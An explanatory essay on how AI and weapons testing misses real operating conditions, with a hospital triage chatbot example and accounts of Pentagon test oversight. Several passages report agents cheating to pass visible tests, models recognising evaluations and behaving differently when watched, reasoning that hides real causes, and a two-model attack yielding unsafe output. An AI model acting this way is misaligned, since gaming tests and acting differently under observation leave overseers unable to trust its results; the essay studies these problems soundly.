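The experiments by Vaid and by Laban and colleagues used instructions in English, although people talk to chatbots in hundreds of languages. Models have usually learned from far more text in English than in a language such as Swahili, so they probably perform worse in Swahili, and a test in English can't measure the difference. Developers may also have checked their safeguards less thoroughly in languages that few of their staff can read.

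Small changes of wording can affect models' scores even within English. In Laban and colleagues' study, the three weakest models lost between 8 and 14 percent of their score when the prompt gave the same facts as a list instead of in ordinary sentences. Stronger models lost less, and they may also lose less when the language changes.

Translating a benchmark is cheap, but a lower score on the translation is hard to interpret because the translator may have made the questions harder or introduced mistakes. To separate the effect of translation from the effect of language, researchers could have fluent speakers answer both versions, or have someone translate the questions back into English and test the model on those. A translated test would still miss questions that only local people would ask, such as how to register for a benefit that exists in one country.

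### A tested version unlike the one people use

Before the American midterm elections in November 2026, researchers for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots voters' questions. NPR reports that 13.9 percent of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. Claude got about one in three wrong, Microsoft's Copilot one in four, and ChatGPT one in ten. Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, so a voter who relied on them might have registered too late.

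Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that the researchers had run part of the test through its application programming interface (API). An API lets a developer's program send questions directly to a model, while the consumer website may add its own instructions, searches and filters. Anthropic said that some key safeguards might not have been active in the test. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's answers through the API and the website in a separate internal study and found them comparable.

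An API lets testers ask thousands of questions in a standard way and keep every answer. But if the website works differently, they have tested something that voters don't use. The same dispute arose in 2024. CBS News' *AI chatbots are serving up wildly inaccurate election information, new study says* reports that Meta dismissed a test of its Llama 2 model because consumers used a different product, Meta AI. Meta said that when it put the same questions to Meta AI, most answers directed users to official sources.

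A small comparison can usually settle such an argument. If Claude were wrong a third of the time through the API but only a tenth of the time on the website, researchers who asked 50 questions through each could expect about 17 wrong answers from the API and five from the website, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The nonprofit apparently made such a comparison, which supports its side, but an internal study persuades fewer people than one they can check.

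For agents, the surrounding software also includes the tools and the permission to use them. In ShellBench, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a software environment called Pi, but lost to it in Anthropic's Claude Code. One of Meta's models scored 56 percent in Pi and 38 percent in Claude Code. The model generally mattered more than the environment, but a ranking from one environment may not hold in another. ShellBench did not test the companies' consumer agents in their own software, so the scores may not match what customers get.

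Even one sentence in an agent's instructions can affect whether it cheats. In Vaid's teams, a third of agents cheated in the first round, when the shared record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a line in their instructions saying that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 single agents given the same line, 30 cheated, compared with four of 68 agents in teams given an empty record without the line. A developer who adds such a line after testing changes the operating conditions, perhaps without realising it.

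### When a model recognises a test

The other missing conditions could in principle be added to a test, but it is harder to recreate the condition of not being tested. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by over 100 experts, that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. This has made reliable safety testing before release harder, and dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

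A model may detect that it is being tested because the task looks artificial or resembles one from its training. If it then behaves differently, the testers have measured only its behaviour under observation. Similarly, a speed camera that drivers can see measures how fast they go past cameras, but gives little information about their speed elsewhere.

Running more trials doesn't correct the error that arises when a model behaves differently in tests it recognises. Suppose a model breaks a safety rule in 0.1 percent of tasks when it recognises a test, and in 5 percent when it doesn't. If it recognises 90 percent of tests, 10,000 trials will produce about 59 violations, nine from the tests it recognised and 50 from the rest. The testers will report a rate of 0.6 percent, with a narrow margin of error. In real use, if the model treats every task as genuine, the rate will be 5 percent.

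Testers could estimate the true rate from the 1,000 tests the model had not recognised if they knew which ones those were. A model sometimes writes in its reasoning that it suspects a test, but as Vaid notes, written reasoning can omit the real causes of a model's behaviour. The unrecognised tests may also be unusual in other ways, such as being shorter.

A model that recognizes a test may still behave exactly as it would have otherwise, just as a careful driver keeps to the speed limit with or without a camera. Recognition matters less when a model solves a difficult problem, because the model has shown that it can. If it fails, or behaves well, the testers have to consider whether it would do the same when it didn't suspect a test.

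### Harder tests and narrower gaps

Some tests are deliberately harder than ordinary use. Agents could not pass Vaid's problems honestly, and OpenAI based its new tests on cases where its model had already misbehaved. Safety testers often look for the worst behaviour they can provoke, so their failure rates may be much higher than ordinary users would see. A good result on such a test is reassuring if the test includes the conditions that make real use difficult, but a set of hostile trick questions can still leave out a friendly conversation that lasts six hours.

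Newer benchmarks also use more realistic material. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) tests chatbots for flattery and other undesirable habits, first on opening questions and then in real multi-turn conversations. All 15 models given both tests broke at least one rule in a larger share of conversations than of opening questions, partly because a conversation gives them more chances to do so. The two rankings were fairly similar, with a correlation of 0.73, so the short test was useful for comparing models, but its ranking was far off for some of them. Claude Opus 4.6 came sixth on opening questions and 14th in conversations, while the newer Claude Opus 5.5 came fourth and fifth.

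The performance gap between single questions and conversations has narrowed for some models. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested how assistants use earlier evidence as a conversation develops. GPT-5 retained 94 percent of its performance, Claude Haiku 4.5 retained 74 percent, and several open models did much worse. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that look up documents before they answer. Most still lost accuracy when a question arrived over several messages, but at least one kept nearly all of it.

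*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used real patients' questions and follow-ups, and GPT-5's average score fell from 75 for the first answer to 59 by the third. Later questions may be harder than the first, so conversation length may not explain the whole drop. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) had users change their minds partway through a conversation, and some models lost up to about 30 percent of their accuracy. On programming tasks, agents such as GPT-5.1 often used up their 100 allowed tool calls before finishing.

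Agents have also improved at real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026, their success rate on the company's own research tasks rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers needed these tasks done, so the figures avoid many of the faults of a benchmark. Success rates also vary widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

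METR has responded by testing more of the work that automatic checks leave out. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest results, published in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks are longer and more open-ended, and some depend on judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, but METR's staff didn't consider any of the evaluations useful.

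## How to find missing conditions and state the limits of a test

METR found gaps in its tests by comparing them with real work. Engineers can do the same for other systems in five steps. They list the conditions of use, describe them precisely, link each one to a requirement and a test, state which ones nobody has tested, and watch for those once the system is in service.

A hospital might want a chatbot for triage, which means deciding how urgently each patient needs care. Patients describe their symptoms, and the chatbot tells them to call an ambulance, come to the emergency department, book an appointment or look after themselves at home. The requirements document covers single messages in English. The developer has tested the chatbot on 1,000 such messages from patients, and in 10 cases it recommended less urgent care than two nurses did. The hospital will accept the chatbot for an operating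 condition only if it can be 95 percent confident that such failures happen less than 3 percent of the time.

### Listing conditions from use

The logs of a hospital's telephone advice line are a good place to start looking for conditions missing from its chatbot's requirements, because they show what callers do and how often. They might show that many callers add a symptom after they have received advice, or that one in ten needs an interpreter. But they leave out people who gave up before anyone answered, and people who speak no English are more likely to give up. The logs also can't show behaviour that wasn't possible by telephone, such as sending the chatbot a photo of a rash.

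Incident reports point to conditions that have already caused harm, including rare ones, but they are a poor guide to frequency. Lin and colleagues note that some US crash reports for automated cars are incomplete or unverified, that several may describe the same crash, and that some companies find out about crashes more easily than others. The totals also don't account for how far the cars drove. Incident reports are therefore more useful for adding conditions to the list than for removing them.

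Nurses, interpreters and patients know things that the logs don't record. A nurse might mention that adult children often write on behalf of a parent and guess at the symptoms. People remember dramatic cases best, though, so the hospital still needs the logs to judge how common each condition is.

Engineers can also find missing conditions by examining the system itself. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* recommends that engineers identify every implicit assumption the Ariane flight software makes about the values it receives, and check these assumptions against the restrictions on the equipment's use. A similar check of the chatbot might show that it reads only the first 2,000 characters of a message. A nurse would be unlikely to think of this limit, but once it is known, the hospital can find out how many patients write longer messages.

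### Describing the conditions precisely

An entry such as "long conversations" is too vague to test. A formal description turns it into a parameter with a range, such as the number of messages, and records how parameters depend on each other. Experts usually write these descriptions. They can often give a sensible range for each parameter but find it much harder to say which combinations occur.

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, propose working out the domain from recorded data instead. Each record becomes a point in a space with one dimension for each parameter. The program gives every point a score of 1 that fades towards zero with distance, and combines the scores at any new position *x*:

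α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × …

Here α₁(x) is the score at *x* from the first record, and so on. If the combined score α(x) reaches a threshold, *x* is inside the domain. Suppose a system has records only at 10 °C and 14 °C, and each score falls to 0.61 at a distance of 2 degrees. At 12 °C the combined score is 1 − 0.39 × 0.39, or about 0.85. At 20 °C it is about 0.01, so with a threshold of 0.5, 20 °C is outside the domain even if the system would work there.

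The scores fade slowly where records lie close together and quickly around isolated ones. Engineers can also mark points they know are outside, and the program lowers the nearby scores until those points fall below a set limit. To choose the threshold, engineers hold back some records and decide what share of similar situations they are willing to exclude by mistake.

Christensen and colleagues tested the method on data for an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose true domain they knew. They set the threshold to exclude at most 10 percent of valid situations. Nearly everything the method placed inside the domain belonged there, but it recognised only 59 percent of the valid test points for vertical manoeuvres and 46 percent for horizontal ones, because the records did not cover large parts of the domain. The 10 percent limit applies only to new situations that resemble the recorded ones.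 The records held back to set the threshold can't be used to find the gaps, because they have the same gaps as the rest.

A domain learned from data therefore has the same gaps as the data. If a valid condition is missing, a monitor that uses the domain will raise a false alarm, which is annoying but usually safe, whereas engineers who use the domain to plan tests will leave that condition untested. The domain can also include unsafe conditions if they appear in the records. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and present the method as a support for experts.

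Wiesbrock's probabilistic models, published in September 2026, add information about how often conditions occur. For a railway, the modeller divides weather, track and signals into classes, looks up how common each class is, and writes rules for how the classes depend on each other, for example that it doesn't snow on hot days. An algorithm then gives the combinations probabilities that match these frequencies and rules, so nobody has to estimate thousands of them by hand. Testers can then draw random cases from the model.

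This works if the list of classes is complete, the frequencies are right, and the system fails equally often throughout each class. Wiesbrock concedes that modellers can hardly divide classes finely enough to guarantee equal failure rates within each class, but argues that any approximation is better than none. An approximation is reasonable for estimating an average, but less reassuring for a rare condition, because a condition that makes up 1 percent of use gets only about ten of 1,000 random trials. Wiesbrock proposes setting a separate requirement for each group that matters, and testing it by keeping the group fixed and sampling everything else.

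The model also helps testers decide how many trials to run. A chatbot will always make some mistakes, so a plan that allows no failures may reject a good one. By the rule of three, 100 trials without a failure would meet the hospital's 3 percent limit. But a chatbot that really fails 1 percent of the time has only a 37 percent chance of a perfect run that long. Wiesbrock uses a standard formula for the number of trials:

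n ≥ (z₁√(p(1 − p)) + z₂√(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p₀ − p)²

Here p is the failure rate the testers expect and p₀ is the highest they will accept. The values z₁ and z₂ depend on the risks they accept of rejecting a good system or accepting a bad one. Both values are 1.645 when each risk is 5 percent. With p at 1 percent and p₀ at 3 percent, the hospital needs about 500 trials.

If tests already exist, testers can sort them into the model's classes and reweight the results by how often each class occurs. This corrects for having too many easy cases, but it can't provide results for a class that was never tested.

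### Whether a general-purpose system has a domain

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) would require a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a general-purpose AI model. Critics may object that nobody could list such a model's domain because, unlike a triage chatbot with one job, it can be asked anything. Khlaaf agrees that assessing the model for every conceivable use is intractable, but argues that nobody should start there. Aviation authorities similarly approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and they have no procedure for approving aircraft in general.

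Khlaaf extends operational design domains beyond driving with five categories:

- the application, such as health or law;
- the people involved, including those whose data the system uses;
- the part of the system through which harm could arise, such as its training data or user interface;
- protected characteristics, such as age, race or disability;
- the assets at stake, such as data or money.

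Assessors work through combinations of operating conditions and record the hazards in a table. One of Khlaaf's entries covers a skin-cancer classifier whose training data under-represents some groups. The trigger is a patient who isn't white, and the possible effect is a missed cancer. The table helps assessors think of conditions they might have overlooked, but Khlaaf does not settle how to estimate the likelihood of each hazard.

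This answers the objection for a hospital that buys a model for triage. It works less well for a company that offers a general assistant to the public, because people will ask it about chest pain even if medicine isn't listed as an intended use. The company can still sort a sample of real conversations by topic, length and language, with a separate category for those that fit nowhere else. If 5 percent end up in that category, the company knows that it hasn't described about 5 percent of the use, but not how dangerous that use is.

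Agents make the objection stronger, because even one job can be hard to describe in advance. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. They note that testers can't specify all of an agent's inputs beforehand, because the agent chooses some of its own sources and tools while it works. In one of their scenarios, an agent proposes moving a maintenance unit between support areas and moving a unit that protects the main force an hour before that force goes into action. A test plan that treats "reassign a unit" as one condition might test only the harmless move.

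Richard and colleagues suggest borrowing the operational design domain from driving, so that commanders trust an agent only in a stated role and context, such as planning. A separate program would check important actions against fixed rules and block any unauthorised ones. They note that the comparison with cars is limited, because weather and road types are fairly easy to state in advance, while military conditions are contested and an enemy will try to create conditions that the system can't handle. They base their argument on published practices rather than trials of military agents, and say that many of their suggested methods are still unproven in this setting.

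The objection therefore rules out only the broad claim that a model or agent is safe for every use. A narrower claim is still possible, because a domain can be described without listing every input. Nobody could list every message that fits the description "single messages in English", but a hospital can tell whether a given message does. For an agent, the description also has to cover which actions are allowed, and something has to enforce it.

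### Tracing each condition to a result

Once the hospital has described its conditions, it can link each one to a requirement, a test and a result. This tracing has to start from the list of conditions. Engineers often start from the requirements and check that each has a test, but on Ariane 5 that would not have exposed the problem, because the trajectory was missing from both the unit's specification and its tests.

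The hospital runs extra tests and draws up the table below. If a conversation fits more than one row, it counts in the lowest one.

| Condition | Expected share of use | Specified | Tested | Trials | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One English message from the patient | 40% | yes | yes | 1,000 | 10 failures | release |
| One English message from a relative or carer | 12% | unclear | yes | 300 | 3 failures | release |
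| Several messages in English | 30% | no | yes | 300 | 24 failures | send to a nurse; fix and retest |
| Another language | 10% | no | no | 0 | unknown | send to a nurse with an interpreter |
| Photo attached | 5% | no | yes | 40 | no failures | send to a nurse; test more |
| Anything else | 3% | no | no | 0 | unknown | send to a nurse; look for new conditions |

The developer's 1 percent failure rate was correct for the messages it tested, but such messages make up only 40 percent of expected use. At the measured rates, failures in the first three rows alone would affect 2.9 percent of all conversations. Conversations with several messages fail far too often. Conversations with photos had no failures, but 40 trials can only show that the failure rate is below about 7 percent, which isn't enough.

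The row for relatives shows a smaller problem that tracing can reveal. The requirement covers "single messages in English" without specifying who writes them, so the developer could reasonably have thought that testing messages from patients was enough. The hospital should rewrite the requirement, or the next version may not undergo the test.

A completed row shows that a test took place, but not that it was a good one. If office staff wrote the 300 relatives' messages, they may have described the symptoms more clearly than a frightened son would. The table should therefore link to the test messages and to the reasons for each decision. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board wanted documents that justify design decisions to get the same attention as the code. It also wanted outside reviewers to consider the substance of the arguments, not just check that verification had taken place.

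Wiesbrock suggests also using the model of the domain as the requirements document. The customer and developer agree on the classes, their frequencies and the reliability required, and testers draw their cases from the same model. This keeps the requirements and tests consistent with each other. But any condition missing from the model will be missing from both, so somebody still has to compare the model with real use.

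### Declaring the limits

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board wanted every mission-critical device to have a declaration of limitation, which would state any restrictions on use that result from how engineers built it. The chatbot's 2,000-character limit is one such restriction. The declaration should also list conditions with too few trials or none, because users can't distinguish these from conditions the chatbot handles well.

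The declaration also has to define what the test measured. Lin and colleagues recommend an "evaluation contract", in which evaluators first state the claim they want to make, then the ability it concerns, the number of opportunities for failure, the conditions it covers, and how they collected the data. The hospital counted advice as a failure only if it wasn't urgent enough. A chatbot that sent everyone to the emergency department would have had no failures, so the hospital has to state in its claim that the test didn't measure whether advice was too urgent.

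Richard and colleagues add that any remaining uncertainty needs an expiry condition and someone responsible for it. With these additions, the hospital could write:

> In October 2026, version 3.1 of the chatbot recommended less urgent care than two nurses did for 10 of 1,000 single English messages from patients and 3 of 300 from relatives or carers. If future messages resemble these, the hospital is 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1.7 percent for patients and, separately, below 2.6 percent for relatives and carers. The tests did not measure advice that was too urgent. The chatbot ignores everything after the first 2,000 characters. It failed too often in conversations with several messages. The hospital has too little evidence about photos and none about other languages or unlisted conditions, so nurses handle all of these. This statement expires on 30 April 2027, or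 earlier if the developer changes the model or its instructions. The head of emergency nursing is responsible for renewing it.

This is much longer than "99 percent accurate", but a manager at another hospital could use it to decide whether the results apply there. Few patients will read it, so the hospital has to build the limits into the service.

### Noticing departures in use

Software can easily detect some departures from the tested conditions, such as a second message, an attachment, a message that is too long or, usually, another language. When it does, the chatbot should stop giving advice, show the emergency number and pass the conversation to a nurse. The hospital estimates that this will happen in 48 percent of conversations, so the hospital has to check that the nurses can cope. In a flu outbreak they could fall behind, as Waymo's remote staff did in the San Francisco power cut.

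Other departures are less clear-cut. Christensen and colleagues suggest using their score as a monitor, because it falls gradually as a system moves away from recorded conditions. Operators could get a warning at one level, and the system could switch to a safer mode at a lower one. If the hospital sets the threshold so that the monitor excludes 10 percent of ordinary messages by mistake, and 520 of its 1,000 daily conversations are of the released kinds, nurses will get about 52 unnecessary cases a day. A looser threshold would save them work but let more unfamiliar messages through.

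The system can also change while the conditions stay the same. Richard and colleagues note that an agent with a memory may behave differently after a few weeks, even if nobody has installed a new version. They suggest keeping a frozen copy of the approved system, giving it a sample of live inputs and comparing its behaviour with that of the system in use. Testers first have to run the same task many times to learn how much the results normally vary. An alarm that keeps adjusting to recent behaviour may miss a slow decline, so it needs a fixed reference as well.

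Adding another agent can also change a system's behaviour. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which attackers got unsafe output 43 percent of the time by combining two models, each of which complied less than 3 percent of the time when attacked alone. They would reopen approval of the whole system when its members or structure change, but acknowledge that nobody has settled how large a change in behaviour should trigger a new approval.

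The hospital should choose its own triggers before the chatbot goes into service, when nobody yet has a reason to explain away a bad result:

- If one condition's share of use changes by more than a quarter, staff review the table within a week.
- If the developer changes the model or its instructions, the hospital repeats the tests before patients use the new version.
- Each week, nurses check 100 random conversations of the released kinds. If they find five or more failures, the hospital suspends the chatbot.

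With a true failure rate of 1 percent, the weekly check would suspend the chatbot by mistake about once in 290 weeks. If the rate rose to 5 percent, the check would have a 56 percent chance of catching it in the first week and a 96 percent chance within four weeks.

The weekly check can also catch new conditions that automatic monitors miss because they look familiar. For example, a patient who speaks little English may use a translation app and send a fluent message in which "tight chest" has become "tight shirt". The software will treat it as an ordinary English message, but a nurse may notice that something is wrong. The hospital can then add machine-translated messages to the table as an untested condition.

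## Who can insist on harder tests

The hospital can add machine-translated messages to its tests because it is both buying the chatbot and testing it. In most large purchases, different people do the buying and the testing, and they benefit from different kinds of tests.

A developer usually gets paid once the system passes, so every hard condition in the plan adds cost and another chance to fail. A broad test helps the developer mainly when its product handles hard conditions better than a competitor's. The buyer's programme manager must keep to a budget and a schedule, and in the US the law requires the programme to pay for operational tests from its own funds. The people who will use the system have the most to gain from a broad test, but they seldom write the plan, and they also lose out if testing delays equipment they need. An independent tester doesn't fund the test or suffer from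 the delay, but gets the blame if it misses a flaw that turns up in service, so it has good reason to ask for hard conditions and may sometimes ask for too many.

### What US law gives the independent tester

In 1971 the Deputy Secretary of Defense told the armed services to give operational testing to commands independent of the developers and eventual users, according to the National Academies. Those commands still belonged to the services that wanted the weapons. In 1983 Congress created DOT&E, which belongs to none of the services. Scandals over poor testing, including rifles that malfunctioned in the Vietnam War, led to that decision, according to a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026).

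The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* gives the Director several powers over major programmes:

- Nobody may begin an operational test until the Director has approved the plan, and the expected funding for it, in writing.
- The Director decides how many missiles, vehicles or other items the service must buy for the test.
- The contractor's employees may not help run the test, except in support jobs they would also do in combat. A contractor that helped develop the system may not set the criteria for judging it.
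- A study based only on computer models, simulations or programme documents doesn't count as the required test.
- Before the department decides on full production, the Director must report on whether the test was adequate and whether the system is effective and suitable for combat. Congress gets exactly the same text as the Secretary of Defense.

The law, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, also lets the Director see any department record they consider necessary and go to the Secretary without anyone's approval.

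These powers cover the test but not the decision that follows. The department can go ahead with a system after an unfavourable report, and it can put one into use before the report exists, as the Navy did with the LRASM 1.1 missile.

DOT&E's power therefore comes mostly from approving test plans. According to DAU's *Operational Testing*, which quotes an older department instruction, the service's testers brief DOT&E on their ideas at least 180 days before a test and deliver the plan at least 60 days before. Once the plan is approved, they need DOT&E's agreement to drop or change any part of it, unless they have to adapt during an event. Because the Navy needed this approval, DOT&E could hold it to 12 missiles for LRASM's early assessment.

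### Testing beyond the requirements

DOT&E claims that it has the authority to test systems in conditions that are not in the requirements. In 2013 it wrote that the goal of an operational test is "not solely to verify that a threshold requirement has been met". It argued that an operational test is usually the only way to find out how a system performs in such conditions.

The law supports this claim because Congress defined an operational test by "realistic combat conditions" and typical military users, without mentioning the requirements document. If a service expects to fight at night, the Director can ask for night trials even if the requirements cover only daylight. The larger charges in the MRAP tests were an example of testing beyond the requirements.

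A bad report doesn't change what a contractor owes, though the contractor might complain that it met its contract. The report shows the buyer and the crews how the system performs where they will use it, and the buyer then decides whether to pay for changes. The services object, with more reason, that an office that doesn't pay for tests can always think of one more condition. DOT&E's answer is to use design of experiments so that a limited number of trials covers the whole envelope, but somebody still has to judge which factors to include.

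The claim has mattered more since August 2025, when Pentagon leaders told the joint body that validated the services' requirements to stop doing so. Fewer outsiders now check those documents, so a missing condition is more likely to go unnoticed until an operational test. In December 2025 Congress also began requiring the Director to ensure that operational testing supports the objectives of the acquisition system. A service in a hurry could cite that duty to oppose an expensive test, although Congress did not change the definition of an operational test.

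### The 2025 staff cuts

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. In his memo, quoted in Navy CRF's *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*, he wrote that a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that hindered the delivery of weapons. According to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), the office had 126 authorised civilian posts before the cuts, and Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year.

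GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) breaks down most of the civilian posts:

| Part of DOT&E | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

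The May column is 37 short of 126. The missing posts may have been in two directorates that the reorganisation abolished.

DOT&E's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some programmes had finished testing, ended or merged, and DOT&E decided that others no longer needed oversight. Even with the shorter list, the number of programmes per civilian post rose from about two to nearly four.

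Staff told GAO that they now had more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. For about two months, they also had trouble getting test data because the cuts interrupted the contract with the institute that stored it. The office lost its senior deputy directors, who ranked roughly equal to two-star generals. Their lower-ranking replacements may find it harder to press a service for an expensive test.

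Losing expertise is particularly damaging when a test plan leaves out an operating condition. An officer who is new to electronic warfare can check that every test has a date and a budget, but may not notice that none of them includes a modern jammer. GAO concluded that the cuts raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls. Defense News notes that GAO did not identify a weapon where this had happened. After one year, that is only mildly reassuring, because flaws that testers miss often stay hidden until somebody uses the system in the wrong conditions.

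Outsiders also have less access to test findings. According to the letter from Senator Warren's office, all of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July 2026. Much of what the public knows about the P-8A, the MRAP and LRASM comes from those reports.

### Programmes outside the usual rules

DOT&E's strongest powers apply to major programmes, but a growing share of weapons are acquired through other routes. One is the middle tier of acquisition, a faster path for prototypes and urgent production. In February 2026, DOT&E oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts. Its staff told GAO that the services could use this route to avoid operational tests, though GAO reported this as a concern and cited no proven case.

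Congress created an alternative testing pathway in Section 218 of the defence act of December 2025. The pathway covers programmes that the Secretary designates and software programmes begun on or after 18 December 2025. PolicyRisk's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs* reproduces the section.

| | Ordinary major programme | Alternative pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Operational test required before full production | yes | no |
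| DOT&E must approve the test plan in advance | yes | no |
| DOT&E can see all the test data | yes | yes |
| DOT&E can report that the testing is inadequate | yes | yes |

On the alternative pathway, DOT&E can still point out a missing condition, but it can't delay the test until the service adds it. Most new AI systems are largely software, so many will probably use this pathway. It has good features too. Services have to collect raw data from operations as well as tests, and the government has to own that data. The law also encourages services to connect real hardware to simulations, which might have saved Ariane 501.

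### Adopting AI models within 30 days

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 puts speed first. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, it lets a Barrier Removal Board waive testing rules that aren't laws, and it requires the department to adopt frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, within 30 days of release.

The Pentagon has had a manual on the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems since December 2024. But the manual is policy, so the board can presumably waive it, and it dates from a time when DOT&E had nearly three times as many civilian posts. The timetables clash as well. If testers deliver a plan 60 days before a test, as in the routine that DAU describes, the deadline for adopting a model passes a month before the test can start. (DOT&E and the testers can agree to go faster.)

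Thirty days can be enough if the tests already exist, because a computer can run a new model through thousands of prepared tasks in a day or two. In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, asked companies for a system to run such tests. Peck reported that the system must work with any developer's model and simulate "operational stress and network degradation". It should also compare people and AI working alone and together, and attack the models with hostile prompts.

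Ordinary benchmarks leave out conditions such as a degraded network. A model that performs well over a fast connection may be useless to a unit whose link keeps dropping. But the proposed system can reproduce only the conditions that somebody has specified, and a call for proposals does not yet provide a working tool. Later in the year, War on the Rocks still described a department that relied on vendors' benchmarks.

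A presidential memorandum in June required agencies to deploy new models within about a month and called for AI that is reliable and controllable. According to War on the Rocks, the memorandum named no office to check for these qualities and provided no money for the checks.

### GAO's review of ten AI projects

In October 2026 GAO published a review of ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools for identifying targets and processing surveillance. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, officials on six projects said their teams had identified risks in using the system "in an operational environment". Officials on four said their requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible-AI tenets, six principles from a 2021 memo that cover matters such as oversight, verification and monitoring.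 Officials on three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment.

The six projects with identified risks aren't necessarily the worst, because testers are supposed to find risks, and a team that has found none may not have looked. The four with misaligned requirements are more worrying, since a test plan based on those requirements will probably have the same gaps. Some projects were at an early stage, however, and most officials reported at least first steps towards following the tenets. GAO selected the ten projects, and officials were describing their own work. Even if the ten had been a random sample, finding four with misaligned requirements would be consistent with a rate of anywhere from 12 to 74 percent across all the projects.

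Nobody can easily insist that projects follow the tenets. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said they come from a memo and don't have the force of a department instruction. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the division meant to help projects apply them had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. Its working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon agreed with GAO that it should address the staffing problem and give the council a charter, but had done neither by 22 October.

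### Speed against testing

Hegseth defended the faster approach in a January 2026 speech, saying that the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Two months earlier, he had said of weapons in general, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." But untested conditions also add operational risk, so his approach works only if early delivery removes more risk than the missing tests add.

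Sometimes it does. Suppose a new armoured vehicle would save three lives a month, and a hard test would delay it by two months, at a cost of six lives. If the test has a 20 percent chance of finding a flaw that would otherwise kill 40 people, it saves eight lives on average and is worth the wait. If the chance is only 10 percent, it saves four, and the army should send the vehicles now. (The numbers are invented.)

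The army may not have to choose between fielding a system quickly and testing it, because US law lets troops start using a system before its operational test is complete. If testers then find a flaw, crews can at least change their tactics while engineers work on a repair. Delay is therefore a much stronger objection to requiring tests before first use than to testing at all.

A second argument is that requirements go out of date, so a long test may prove only that a weapon meets a need that has since changed. The Defense Science Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) accepts this concern and recommends that the Pentagon reassess what adversaries can do throughout development. But outdated requirements are a reason to update the test conditions, which an independent tester can do without waiting for new requirements. A lighter test against the same outdated requirements would give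 users even less of what they need.

Advocates of speed also say that people learn faster from using a system than from testing it. The Defense Science Board partly agrees. It notes that much of the insight into a system comes after formal testing ends, and it wants testing to continue through training and operations. Learning from use works well for software that engineers can repair in days, if somebody records what happens. The Patriot had no built-in recorder, so the Army learned little from its own Patriot batteries.

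However, people who use a system learn only how it performs in the conditions they encounter. Combat experience with the Marine Corps' Harvest HAWK kit came almost entirely from daytime attacks, and a weapon in peacetime service may never face enemy jamming. Training exercises have a similar weakness. The instruction that DAU quotes says that combining tests with exercises is efficient but "inherently increases the risk that a significant problem will not be discovered".

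Better-organised testing can also save time. In December 2025 GAO compared the Pentagon's policies with those of companies that bring complex products to market quickly. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*, those companies involve testers early, test repeatedly as the design develops, and keep asking users for their views. GAO made 13 recommendations along these lines. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to the letter from Senator Warren's office, the Pentagon had acted on none of them by August 2026.

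Lighter testing before use makes most sense when a failure would do little harm and engineers could fix it quickly, as with an AI tool that drafts routine reports but not one that picks targets. According to War on the Rocks, the 30-day deadline applies regardless of this difference.

### Intended purpose under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which doesn't cover purely military systems, leaves more of the decision to the developer, or "provider". Its main testing rules apply to high-risk systems, which include emergency patient triage tools like the hospital's chatbot. The provider states the system's intended purpose, including the conditions of use, and has to test that it performs consistently for that purpose, so a provider that limits this to "single messages in English" has less to test.

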